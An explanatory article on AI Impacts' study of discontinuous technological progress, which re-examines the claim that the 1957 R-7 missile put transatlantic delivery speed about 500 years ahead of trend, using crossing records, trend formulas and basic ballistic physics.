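# Intercontinental missiles as a case of sudden technological progress: the AI Impacts study

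## The question AI Impacts asked and how it measured sudden progress

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). An ICBM is a rocket that fires its engines briefly and then coasts unpowered to a target on another continent. AI Impacts calculated in *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020) that the R-7 put the speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of its past trend.

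AI Impacts, a research project based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, studies the likely effects of artificial intelligence that matches human abilities. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014. The missile study is part of its larger *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), whose primary authors are Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. They assembled historical records for 38 technological trends, including bridge spans, the power of explosives and the strength of chess programs, and looked for points where progress jumped ahead of its earlier trend. The frequency of these jumps could then serve as a starting estimate of how likely one is in AI, which evidence about AI itself would raise or lower.

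### How the investigation grew

AI Impacts published the first version of *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014), a list of examples, on 31 December 2014. Nine days later, *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) introduced the project with two cases. The first nuclear weapons brought roughly 6,000 years' worth of progress in explosive power per unit of weight. A new class of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, brought about 150 years' worth of progress in the temperature at which superconductors work.

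In *Introducing research bounties* (2015), Grace announced that AI Impacts would pay for more examples. Under the terms published in August 2015, a good example earned $50 to $500, with the top price for one as good as nuclear weapons. The ideal example was a large change in a broad category of technology in less than a year. The offer closed in November 2016. AI Impacts was a small operation. In *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015), Grace reported two grants, $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, which together paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

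Several people added cases over the following years, using somewhat different methods, and in 2019 AI Impacts tried to make the methods consistent. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported the results in April 2020. Ten events, including the first ICBM, had each produced a clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress in at least one trend.

AI Impacts has not revised those results. It published the missile study on 7 February 2020 and last updated it on 23 April of that year. The file on the project's wiki changed again in September 2022, but the findings stayed the same. The overview of the whole investigation, last updated in March 2021, also gives the 2020 totals. AI Impacts remains active under Grace and now lists her three co-authors as past contributors. Its best-developed line of work today is a recurring survey, most recently *Advanced AI according to 1,580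 researchers*.

### Why a jump in AI would matter

Grace argued in 2015 that which other evidence is useful depends on whether AI progress is gradual or sudden. If AI approaches human ability gradually, a forecaster can measure how fast it is improving and how far it has to go, or track how quickly machines replace workers. If the last stretch comes in one leap, those indicators are much less informative. She listed reasons some observers expected a leap. A single insight can transform software, and a new algorithm can be used without building a factory. Intelligent behaviour might rest on a few simple ideas. AI might also speed up the writing of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

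AI Impacts also reasoned that if advanced AI arrived in a large jump, it would arguably be more likely to shift power on a large scale, to come sooner than predicted, and to be disruptive and dangerous. Researchers would then do better to study how to prepare, or how to get some warning, than to ask when present trends will reach human level.

The question bears on AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is discontinuous if progress breaks from its earlier trend, so even a fast takeoff can be continuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a shift in the arguments about AI safety, which some observers had taken for a complete change of assumptions, was only a loss of confidence in a discontinuous takeoff. People could still worry about a fast, continuous one. The essay traces the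 expectation of a discontinuity to two ideas, recursive self-improvement and a threshold in capability. It supports the second with a quoted argument from evolution that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA yet differ enormously in what they can do, which weakly suggests that general intelligence becomes far more powerful once its last component is in place.

The forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies on accelerating progress and does not require a single leap. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, starts from an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. It expects that 2027 will likely bring automated researchers good enough that a company would rather rely on them alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

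In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Grace distinguished a jump in technology from a rapid change within one system, which people confuse with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had compared AI to a nuclear pile, which passes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive. That is a change within one system, whereas Grace's data showed a jump in explosives technology. Nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. The historical investigation covers jumps in technology, measured by the best performance anyone had achieved by a given date.

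### Choosing the cases

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure AI Impacts used as of December 2019. The researchers first collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed suddenly. Some came through the bounty, and others through personal contacts and questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers found a few more by searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They never examined, or never finished examining, about fifty of the suggestions.

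The researchers then had to choose what to measure. For example, the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, could have improved the amount one worker cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of injuries to workers. A jump in one of these metrics doesn't imply a jump in the others. The researchers favoured metrics that seemed likely to jump and for which they could find data. They avoided metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

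AI Impacts chose the cases largely because they looked sudden, so they are not a random sample, and it describes the collection as heavily skewed towards large jumps. It treats the frequency of jumps in the collection as a loose upper bound on their frequency in similar technologies. The bound is loose because the researchers followed some trends for only a short part of their history and may have missed jumps outside it. The skew matters a good deal for any claim about how common jumps are, but much less for the size of the R-7's lead, which depends on the record of Atlantic crossings and the trend inferred from it.

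### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the past rate, so bridges, explosives and missiles can be compared on one scale. A *discontinuity* is progress that arrives at least ten years ahead of the past trend. A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is *moderate*, and one of at least 100 years is *large*.

The calculation needs three points. Let x₀ be the value at the start of the trend, in year t₀; x₁ the last record before the new development, in year t₁; and x₂ the new record, in year t₂. For a linear trend, which adds the same amount each year, the past rate is

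r = (x₁ − x₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

and the discontinuity, in years, is

D = (x₂ − x₁) / r − (t₂ − t₁).

An exponential trend grows by the same percentage each year, so logarithms take the place of the plain differences:

g = ln(x₁ / x₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

D = ln(x₂ / x₁) / g − (t₂ − t₁).

In both cases the first term is the number of years the old trend would have needed to cover the new ground, and the second subtracts the years that actually passed. AI Impacts gives a linear example. The last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been two units a year. A new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years, just below the threshold for a large one.

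The subtraction keeps a delayed catch-up from counting as a leap. If the 800 units had arrived a century after the 600, the old trend would have reached 800 by then, and D would be zero.

Whether a rapid but smooth acceleration counts as a discontinuity depends on how often someone set or wrote down a record. Suppose progress runs at k times its old rate for the T years between one record and the next. The new record then lies (k − 1)T years ahead of a linear trend. At double the old pace, the two records would have to be ten years apart for the second to count as a discontinuity. At ten times the old pace, little more than a year would be enough.

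### Where judgment enters

AI Impacts let its researchers decide what the past trend was, and the arithmetic after that was simple. They reconsidered the trend at each data point, using only what had happened up to then. For instance, if a record was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they might compare a 1992 development with a straight line from 1967 and ignore the earlier years. They calculated the trend's rate as the average between its first and last points instead of fitting a line through all the points, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of starting point and is unaffected by the values in between.

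The shape of the trend can matter even more. The researchers assumed a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly followed something else. They tended to treat curves that did not bend upwards as linear, and in ambiguous cases they leaned towards exponential. For a rising trend, choosing the exponential is cautious because an exponential curve through two points stays above the straight line through them after the second point. It therefore reaches any given height sooner, which makes the discontinuity smaller. In the example above, growth of a third of one per cent a year (two units on 600) would reduce the 95 years to about 81.

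The gap between linear and exponential estimates grows with the size of the leap. By Grace's figures, the effectiveness of explosives relative to TNT had risen from about 0.5 to 2 in roughly a thousand years before 1945, and the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. That increase would have taken some three million years at the earlier linear rate, but thousands of years at the earlier doubling rate, which Grace used.

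An estimate of how many years ahead of its time a technology was always depends on the curve assumed for earlier progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was around 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But warship sizes had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date, and measured against that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

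After a single jump, the researchers did not assume that progress had become permanently faster. They generally started a new trend at the third point, after two jumps in a row. Until then they kept the old trend, averaging the first jump over the trend's whole length, so a second jump soon afterwards could still count as a large discontinuity. This happened with the Egyptian pyramids. The record height for structures had taken seven thousand years to rise from five metres to thirteen before the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. The next record, the Meidum pyramid, also counted as a large discontinuity, but Grace discounted it because nobody could say with confidence how the trend should have continued after Djoser.

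The researchers measured a development only if they had at least two earlier data points, since otherwise there was no trend to compare it with. They entered the best figure they were confident of. If they knew only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015, which makes the advance itself look less sudden.

Meidum failed the last test, which was whether a discontinuity was *robust*, meaning that a researcher judged it to be a clear departure from an established trend and not an artefact of sparse or noisy data. This judgment used no formula or statistical threshold. Grace described the verdicts as her own, and explained that the more ambiguous the trend, the larger a jump had to be to fall clearly outside it. She expected further checking to change many details, but would have been surprised if the list of ten large, robust events gained or lost more than three entries.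 The R-7 is on that list, so she judged the record of Atlantic crossings before 1957 to be regular enough for the missile to be a clear departure from it.

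## What the record of Atlantic crossing speeds shows

AI Impacts compared the R-7 with earlier systems that could have carried a weapon across the Atlantic, taking the fastest real one at each date and measuring its average speed over the crossing. The systems did not need to have carried weapons on that route, so steamships and airliners count along with bombers. AI Impacts used the route each vehicle took, even if a straighter one would have been quicker. Measuring speed instead of time roughly corrects for the length of the route, but not for tailwinds.

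### Where the speeds come from

Until 1957 the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was also the fastest way to send a person, so most of the speeds appear in a companion study of passenger travel. AI Impacts collected the speeds from online sources and did not verify them. Every record from 1841 to 1909 comes from Wikipedia's page on the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the passenger liner with the fastest crossing in regular service. Shipping lines apparently wanted the title, so these records are closely spaced and probably fairly complete, though some other kind of ship may have been faster. From 1919 aircraft held the record. AI Impacts gathered those speeds from scattered sources and stopped when moderate searching turned up no more.

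The record has a long gap before the steamships. For the years between Columbus and 1841, the fastest crossings the researchers knew of came from a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages. Only three of these voyages set speed records, and all three were far faster than the rest. Their speeds might be errors, or the ships might have differed from the others in type or circumstances, in which case ships in other trades had probably gone faster still. AI Impacts therefore measured no discontinuities between 1493 and 1841, although it used the slave-ship data to estimate longer trends. The gap does not affect the figure for the R-7, which depends only on flights from 1937 onwards.

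AI Impacts found six discontinuities. It assumed an exponential trend for Columbus and linear trends for the other five. The fifth column below shows the figures for those five recalculated with an exponential trend through the same points.

| Year | Vehicle | Knots | Years ahead (AI Impacts) | Years ahead on an exponential trend | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 | 1,465 | No |
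| 1884 | Steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 | 8 | No |
| 1919 | First World War bomber, first non-stop flight | 106 | 351 | 101 | Yes |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 | 14 | No |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 | 12 | No |
| 1957 | R-7 | about 10,000 | about 500 | 28 | Yes |

AI Impacts judged only the jumps in speed from the 1919 flight and the R-7 to be robust. It considered the trend before Columbus's second voyage too short to mean much. He may have crossed faster simply because he had better weather, a more experienced crew and a known destination. The *Oregon*'s gain was small enough to be noise. The Condor and the Constellation came after the 1919 flight had changed the trend, and there were too few data points since then to establish a new one.

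Crossing speeds before the 1919 flight are much better documented. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Steamships had set more than fifty speed records over 68 years, raising the speed from 11 knots to 26. Even against an exponential trend, the flight's speed came about a century early.

AI Impacts reached the same verdict on the R-7 for a different reason. It did not consider the earlier trend clear, but thought the jump was very big compared with any plausible trend.

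### How the calculation gives 524 years

AI Impacts drew the trend before the R-7 from two flights, one at 138.4 knots in mid-1937 and the Constellation's at 287.5 knots in October 1945. The linear rate between them is

r = (287.5 − 138.4) / (1945.75 − 1937.52) = 18.1 knots a year.

At that rate, the climb from 287.5 to 10,000 knots would have taken 536 years. The R-7 flew about 12 years after the Constellation, so

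D = 536 − 12 = 524 years,

which AI Impacts rounds to about 500. An exponential trend through the same two flights grows by 9.3 per cent a year, doubling roughly every eight years. It would have needed 40 years to reach 10,000 knots, which leaves the R-7 only 28 years ahead. A large discontinuity has become a moderate one, with no change to the data.

AI Impacts gave the exponential reading a weight of 0.2 and the linear reading a weight of 0.8. The weighted arithmetic average of the two results is 425 years, and the weighted geometric average is 292 years. The published figure of about 500 years is the linear result alone. Averaging does little to resolve the uncertainty, because the two results differ by a factor of nearly twenty and neither average corresponds to a plausible trend.

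The argument for a straight line is that growth in speed did not accelerate across the few flights available to AI Impacts. Speed rose by about 33 knots a year between the 1937 flight and the Condor in 1938, and by 16 knots a year from then until the Constellation. AI Impacts tends to treat such curves as linear. But three flights in eight years are weak evidence for extrapolating across five centuries, and growth did accelerate over the record as a whole. The speed of the fastest crossing rose by 15 knots between 1841 and 1909, and by 180 knots between 1919 and 1945.

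Starting the trend in 1841, when the fastest liner averaged 10.98 knots, widens the gap between the linear and exponential estimates. The R-7 is then about 3,650 years ahead of a linear trend and 101 years ahead of an exponential one. The longer period includes decades of slow progress by steamship, which lowers the rate and makes the missile look further ahead of its time. AI Impacts' choice of 1937 was therefore cautious, but its choice of a linear trend increased the estimate by more than the later start reduced it.

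AI Impacts also put the R-7 at least 100 years ahead. It reasoned that the missile could have fallen below that mark only by travelling horizontally at less than 2,314 knots, too slowly to cross the ocean. But this floor assumes the linear trend as well. It is the speed at which 18.1 knots a year gives a lead of exactly a century:

287.5 + 18.1 × 111.9 ≈ 2,314.

A missile would have had to travel at about six million knots, or roughly one per cent of the speed of light, to be a century ahead of the exponential trend through the same two flights, so no rocket could have produced a large discontinuity relative to that trend.

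A lead of 28 years can still be a large jump in speed when the trend is steep. If the record had kept growing at 9.3 per cent a year after 1945, it would have been about 830 knots in August 1957. The R-7 was about twelve times as fast. This supports the verdict that the R-7 was a clear departure from the trend, though the claim of 500 years still has little support.

Later piloted aircraft offer a rough check on the two curves. In 1974 the SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, crossed at 1,569 knots. That was well above the roughly 810 knots that the linear trend from 1937 and 1945 would have given by then, and well below the exponential trend's 3,700 or so. The SR-71 came too late to count towards the R-7's lead, but its speed suggests that neither curve stayed accurate for long.

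### How fast the R-7 was

AI Impacts estimated that the first ICBMs averaged at least 5,000 knots, and probably about 10,000. It based this on the R-7's planned speed of 13,000 knots and on later ICBMs, which seem to reach at least 10,000, though it was unsure whether that speed included vertical motion. At 5,000 knots, the R-7 would be 248 years ahead of the linear trend and 20 years ahead of the exponential one. Halving the speed therefore changes the result much less than switching from a linear to an exponential trend.

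The R-7 did not cross the Atlantic either, but it belongs in the record because it had the range to do so. On its first successful flight, on 21 August 1957, it travelled 6,500 kilometres across the Soviet Union towards the Kamchatka peninsula, according to The Space Review. The distance from New York to London is about 5,600 kilometres.

At ten thousand knots, the R-7 was about 35 times as fast as the Constellation, the previous record holder on AI Impacts' list. The next largest jump, the 1919 flight, multiplied the speed by four. Calculating the R-7's ratio requires no trend fitted to earlier flights, but it does depend on having the right previous record. AI Impacts lists no aircraft between 1945 and 1957, when air forces were switching to jets.

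### The missing jets

A gap just before a jump can make steady progress look sudden. AI Impacts checked for this in its passenger study, where Concorde set a record in 1973 after fifteen years without one. Even if someone had flown in 1965 as fast as the best subsonic crossing of 1979, Concorde would still have been around twenty years ahead. The gap before the R-7 needs the same test, and several documented flights can fill it.

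Within weeks of the Constellation's crossing, a British Mosquito, a twin-engined military aircraft, made a routine flight from Newfoundland to Cornwall. *Mosquito's Record* (1945), a short item in New Zealand's Gisborne Herald on 25 October 1945, gave the time as five hours and ten minutes. The shortest route is about 1,850 nautical miles, so the average speed was roughly 360 knots. On 31 January 1951, the American pilot Charles Blair flew a piston-engined Mustang fighter from New York to London at an average of about 390 knots, calculated from the distance and time in the RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1951*.

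Jets then took the record. In February 1951 an English Electric Canberra, a British twin-jet bomber, flew from Northern Ireland to Gander in Newfoundland in 4 hours 37 minutes. It averaged 386 knots into headwinds of 90 miles an hour, according to This Day in Aviation's *21 February 1951*, but set no official record because the Royal Air Force had not asked for observers. The test pilot Roland Beamont flew the same route in another Canberra that August. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), the world governing body for air sports, ratified his speed of 774 kilometres an hour (418 knots), according to its *Roland Prosper Beamont (GBR)*. On 26 August 1952 he set another ratified FAI record, flying from Gander to Belfast at 975 kilometres an hour (526 knots). The following year an American B-47 jet bomber flew slightly faster, from Maine to England, at 616 miles an hour (535 knots),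 a record Time described as unofficial.

All of these flights meet AI Impacts' definition. The Canberra and the B-47 were bombers, and the route between Newfoundland and Ireland is essentially the one Alcock and Brown flew in 1919. The 1952 crossing is the best replacement for the Constellation because it has an exact date and was officially confirmed. Using it reduces the R-7's jump from 35-fold to 19-fold.

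The table recalculates the R-7's lead for each choice of starting point, previous record and trend. AI Impacts published only the 524-year figure. The other figures come from the same formulas, with a missile speed of 10,000 knots throughout.

| Start of trend | Record before the R-7 | Years ahead, linear | Years ahead, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liner, 1841 | Constellation, 1945 | 3,650 | 101 |
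| First non-stop flight, 1919 | Constellation, 1945 | 1,400 | 82 |
| Flight in 1937 | Constellation, 1945 | 524 | 28 |
| Liner, 1841 | Canberra, 1952 | 2,040 | 80 |
| First non-stop flight, 1919 | Canberra, 1952 | 740 | 56 |
| Flight in 1937 | Canberra, 1952 | 365 | 28 |

With a straight-line trend from AI Impacts' starting point, adding the missing bomber shortens the R-7's lead by about 160 years. The lead is still a large discontinuity, and would be even at 5,000 knots, when it would be about 170 years. Using the B-47 instead gives roughly 380 years, slightly more than using the Canberra does, because the record had barely risen in the year between them.

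The exponential result from 1937 stays at 28 years because the Canberra lies almost exactly on that curve. Exponential growth at the 1937 to 1945 rate would have brought the record to about 531 knots by August 1952, and Beamont averaged 526 in the Canberra. The linear trend would have reached only 412. Between the Constellation and the Canberra, the record rose by an average of 35 knots a year, nearly twice the rate AI Impacts used, so it no longer shows the flattening that favoured a linear trend.

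The match is partly luck, because Beamont was flying east in 1952 and Atlantic winds usually favour that direction. The Mustang's speed in 1951 was very close to the straight line, and Beamont's westward record in August 1951 was nearer to the line than to the exponential curve. If nobody beat the B-47 before August 1957, the record had moved back towards the line by then. Even so, a weight of only 0.2 for the exponential reading is hard to defend once the jets are included. The R-7 remains a discontinuity because every exponential result in the table is above ten years, but only the longest trend with the Constellation as its last record gives more than a hundred years.

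### Pilotless crossings before the R-7

AI Impacts could find no fast, pilotless way of crossing the Atlantic before the ICBM, but an aircraft had made a slow crossing without a pilot's help ten years earlier. On 21 September 1947, an American C-54 transport took off automatically from Newfoundland and landed in England twelve hours and five minutes later. The crew on board left the automatic equipment alone throughout, according to *Navigation in Automatic Flight* (published online in 2010). Over the 2,400 miles reported in This Day in Aviation's *1 September 1947*, the aircraft averaged about 173 knots, well below the Constellation's speed.

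The Snark is a more serious challenge. It was an American cruise missile, in effect a small unmanned jet, which the US Air Force meant to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. *The 6555th, Chapter II, Section 3*, a US Air Force unit history on the Federation of American Scientists website, dates the Snark's first flights to Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic, to 31 October and 5 December 1957. The first was ten weeks after the R-7's success.

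AI Impacts counts any system that could have crossed the Atlantic, and the Snark missile may have been able to do so before the R-7. The Air Force had flown a Snark more than 2,000 miles by April 1956, according to the newsreel script Learning on Screen's *NoS 46530 commentary* (1956). That December, another Snark stopped responding to commands on a test flight from Florida and disappeared toward Brazil. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004) estimates from its fuel that it could have flown about 2,450 miles. Newfoundland is less than 2,100 miles from Northern Ireland, so a Snark launched there could probably have reached Europe before the R-7 flew.

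It is doubtful that the Snark could have usefully delivered a weapon. The runaway missile had drifted eight miles off course for every hundred it flew. According to FAS's *SM-62 Snark*, about half the missiles would land more than 20 miles from the target on flights of up to 2,100 miles. The Snark cruised at nine-tenths of the speed of sound, or about 516 knots at high altitude. The Canberra had already crossed the Atlantic slightly faster in 1952 with a crew aboard, so counting the Snark would not change the record that the R-7 broke.

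## Why the first ocean-crossing missile had to be a jump

The missiles of the 1940s were already faster than any aircraft, but none could cross an ocean, so none set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Grace argued in 2020 that the first missile with enough range was bound to break the existing record by a wide margin. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to land a given distance away, it must be moving fast enough when its engines stop. Getting from North America to Europe this way requires a speed far higher than any aircraft of the 1950s could reach.

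### How range determines speed

The R-7's designers controlled its range by controlling its speed. Siddiqi (2007) describes the sequence in *Iskusstvennyy sputnik zemli*, a history of the first satellite launch. The central core and four boosters all fired at lift-off. The boosters fell away at an altitude of about 50 kilometres, and the core carried on to an altitude of 170 kilometres, 700 kilometres from the launch site. For the last 20 to 30 seconds of powered flight, the main engine was off and four small steering engines added a little more speed. When the missile reached the required velocity, a radio command shut them down, and the 5.5-ton payload coasted the rest of the way, for a total range of up to about 8,000 kilometres.

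The simplest calculation treats the Earth as flat and ignores both the air and the distance covered under power. A missile launched at speed v and angle θ stays up for 2v sin θ / g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It moves horizontally at v cos θ throughout, so its range is

R = v² sin 2θ / g.

For a given launch speed, the range is greatest at 45 degrees, where R = v² / g. The horizontal speed is then

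v cos 45° = √(gR / 2).

Over 1,600 miles, roughly the shortest Atlantic crossing, this comes to about 6,900 knots, which Grace rounded to 7,000. Even at that speed, a missile in 1957 would have been about 350 years ahead of AI Impacts' linear trend and 24 years ahead of the exponential one.

Range sets only a minimum launch speed, and a missile can cross more slowly if it flies a steeper path. Its horizontal speed at launch angle θ is √(gR / (2 tan θ)). At 60 degrees this is about 5,200 knots, and the launch must be 7 per cent faster than the minimum. But to cross as slowly as the Canberra jet bomber did in 1952, a missile would have to launch almost straight up at more than 40 kilometres a second. That is about four times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity, so the missile would not return to Earth.

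Over thousands of kilometres the curve of the Earth matters too. The ground falls away beneath the missile, which can therefore start a little slower. Its path is part of an ellipse with the Earth's centre at one focus, and its launch speed depends only on the size of that ellipse:

v² = GM (2/r − 1/a),

where GM is the strength of the Earth's gravity, r is the Earth's radius and a is half the length of the ellipse. The smallest ellipse through both the launch site and the target therefore needs the least speed. From any point on an ellipse, the distances to the two foci add up to 2a. The launch site and the target are each a distance r from the Earth's centre, so each must be 2a − r from the second focus. That distance is shortest when the second focus lies halfway along the straight line between them, and it then equals r sin(φ/2), where φ = R/r is the angle between the two places as seen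 from the Earth's centre. Substituting 2a = r(1 + sin(φ/2)) gives the minimum launch speed:

v² = (2GM / r) × sin(φ/2) / (1 + sin(φ/2)).

For 1,600 miles, this is about 8,900 knots, compared with 9,800 on a flat Earth.

A missile's average speed over the ground is lower than its launch speed, because part of its velocity is upwards and it slows as it climbs. A missile launched at 8,900 knots on a 1,600-mile flight averages only about 6,100 knots, which is the figure to compare with the speed of a ship or an aircraft.

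AI Impacts may have mixed launch speed with average speed in its estimate of 10,000 knots for the R-7. It relied on a planned speed of 13,000 knots, which is almost certainly a launch speed, because the formula gives 13,200 knots for a range of 8,000 kilometres. A flight of that length takes 28 minutes and averages about 9,300 knots over the ground. (Siddiqi gives a flight time of around 18 minutes, which must be too short, because the missile would have had to average more than its launch speed.) Between New York and London, the R-7 would have averaged about 8,200 knots, or slightly less allowing for the time it spent accelerating. At that speed, it was 425 years ahead of the linear trend instead of 524, and 26 years ahead of the exponential one instead of 28.

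### The rockets that were too short-ranged to count

The jump depended on timing as well as physics. Rockets reached 6,100 knots in the 1950s, whereas aircraft would have reached that speed in about 1980 on AI Impacts' exponential trend and in the 2260s on its linear trend. As Grace pointed out, there would have been no jump if rockets had improved only as fast as aircraft, because aircraft would have been just as fast by the time a rocket could cross the ocean.

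Rockets had been improving for fifteen years by then. In October 1942 the German V-2 flew 190 kilometres, according to Everything Everywhere's *The V1 and V2 Rockets*. The Soviet Union copied it as the R-1, which hit a target area 288 kilometres away in October 1948, according to Anatoly Zak's spaceflight history site, RussianSpaceWeb. Zak writes that the next missile, the R-2, had a range of 600 kilometres and began its main test series in October 1950. RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-5 ballistic missile* lists a range of up to 1,200 kilometres for the R-5, first launched in March 1953. The United States then flew a test rocket, the Jupiter-C, about 5,400 kilometres in September 1956, according to Siddiqi.

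The speeds in this table come from the round-Earth formula and assume that each missile took the path needing the least speed.

| Missile | Date | Range (km) | Launch speed (knots) | Average speed over the ground (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 | October 1942 | 190 | 2,640 | 1,860 |
| R-1 | October 1948 | 288 | 3,230 | 2,280 |
| R-2 | October 1950 | 600 | 4,610 | 3,240 |
| R-5 | March 1953 | 1,200 | 6,370 | 4,450 |
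| Jupiter-C | September 1956 | 5,400 | 11,740 | 8,070 |
| R-7 | August 1957 | 6,500 | 12,450 | 8,610 |

The V-2 of 1942 climbed to 53 miles, higher than the ideal path for its range, so it probably covered the ground more slowly than the table shows. For the Jupiter-C, the formula gives a peak of about 1,030 kilometres, close to the nearly 1,100 that Siddiqi reports.

By this estimate, the V-2 was nearly twice as fast in 1942 as the Fairey Delta 2, the British jet that took the airspeed record in 1956. But rockets lacked range. AI Impacts' Atlantic record counts a vehicle's speed only if the vehicle can cover a minimum distance, and fifteen years of progress in rocketry took place below that range threshold.

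Applying AI Impacts' formula to the missiles alone shows how much of the jump was new. From the V-2 to the R-5, the linear rate is

r = (4,450 − 1,860) / (1953.20 − 1942.76) = 248 knots a year,

and the R-7's lead is

D = (8,610 − 4,450) / 248 − 4.4 = 12 years.

The R-7's speed was between three and four years ahead of an exponential trend, too little to count as a discontinuity. The exponential trend is the better choice under AI Impacts' own rules, because missile speeds rose faster after 1948 than before. In range, the R-7 was 50 years ahead of a linear trend and five years ahead of an exponential one. All these figures leave out the Jupiter-C. If it is counted as the previous record, the R-7 was at most two years ahead on any of these measures.

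The Jupiter-C also raises a problem for the Atlantic record. It flew far enough to get from Newfoundland to Ireland eleven months before the R-7's success. Its top stage was a dummy filled with sand, and it could have lifted only a small weapon, but AI Impacts sets no minimum payload weight. If the Jupiter-C counts, the jump stays about the same size but moves from August 1957 to September 1956 and from a Soviet rocket to an American one. We would expect this if Grace is right, because her argument applies to whichever missile first flew far enough.

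AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) covers many of the same rockets, but altitude records have no range threshold. The V-2 reached 85 kilometres in 1942, about twice the height of shells from the Paris Gun, the German artillery piece that had held the record since 1918. AI Impacts put that flight 120 years ahead of the trend, and another V-2 flight in 1944 only 11 years ahead. It judged neither jump robust, because the earlier trend was sparse and the Paris Gun had itself just made a large jump. The R-7 is not listed as a discontinuity. AI Impacts was unsure how high it went, but estimated that even 3,000 kilometres would have been only four years ahead of the trend. Rockets had been setting altitude records since 1942, so a higher one in 1957 was not very surprising.

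The size of the R-7's jump depended partly on which Soviet missile worked first, because an aircraft of intermediate speed could have made it smaller. Soviet engineers proposed one in 1950, an unmanned cruise missile that would fly 6,000 to 7,000 kilometres at about 1,600 to 1,900 knots. According to Siddiqi's *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program*, the order that Stalin signed in February 1953 to develop an intercontinental missile covered both ballistic and cruise designs. One of the resulting cruise missiles, the Burya, was on the launch pad in the summer of 1957, but a faulty valve stopped that launch, and its long flights came only after the R-7's success. If it had flown across a continent a year earlier, the R-7 would have beaten the record by a factor of four or five instead of about sixteen.

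### The same threshold in 1919

Grace explained the 1919 jump in a similar way. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But this comparison favors the aircraft, because it uses the aircraft's top speed and the liner's average over a whole voyage. Grace thought the aircraft was probably not ahead at all on equal terms.

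The first aircraft could fly only hundreds of feet, and sixteen years passed before one could cross the Atlantic without stopping. In that time aircraft became much faster than ships, but the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing did not reflect this until Alcock and Brown landed in Ireland. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in airspeed records themselves between 1903 and the Fairey Delta 2's flight in 1956. Flying in stages did not make up for the lack of range, as the first crossing with stops, a few weeks before Alcock and Brown's, took more than ten days.

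The case for an unavoidable jump is stronger for the missile than for the aircraft. An aircraft can trade speed for range by carrying more fuel, so a slow aeroplane with large tanks might have crossed first and set a modest record. The size of the 1919 jump therefore depended on how fast aircraft had become by the time they had enough range to cross. A ballistic missile has to reach thousands of knots to cover the distance at all.

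### Who saw it coming

Grace also claimed that someone watching the trends could plausibly have predicted the jump, and the ranges in the table give that claim some support. From the V-2's first long flight to the R-5, missile range grew by about 19 per cent a year. If that growth had continued after March 1953, range would have reached 1,600 miles in mid-1957. Measuring the growth from the roughly 320 kilometres that V-2s could reach in autumn 1944 moves that date to early 1958. The Jupiter-C flew more than 1,600 miles before either date, and the R-7 flew within months of both.

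Few people could have drawn that line at the time. The Soviet figures were secret, and the American Redstone missile, which first flew in August 1953, had about the same range as the V-2. A Western observer relying on American missiles would have seen almost no growth in range in nearly a decade. The trend also doesn't predict that the R-7 would fly so much further than it needed to cross the Atlantic. The R-7 needed a range of about 8,000 kilometres to reach the United States from Soviet territory, and the trend would not have reached that range until about the end of 1963.

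Experts disagreed about the prospects for an intercontinental missile. Before the war ended, Germany was working on plans for one that could hit America, according to PBS's *ground war*. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee that nobody knew how to build an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb, and that nobody would for a very long time. He advised Americans to leave it out of their thinking. The R-7 flew less than twelve years later. But Bush was talking about a weapon that could hit a chosen city, which is much harder than sending something across an ocean.

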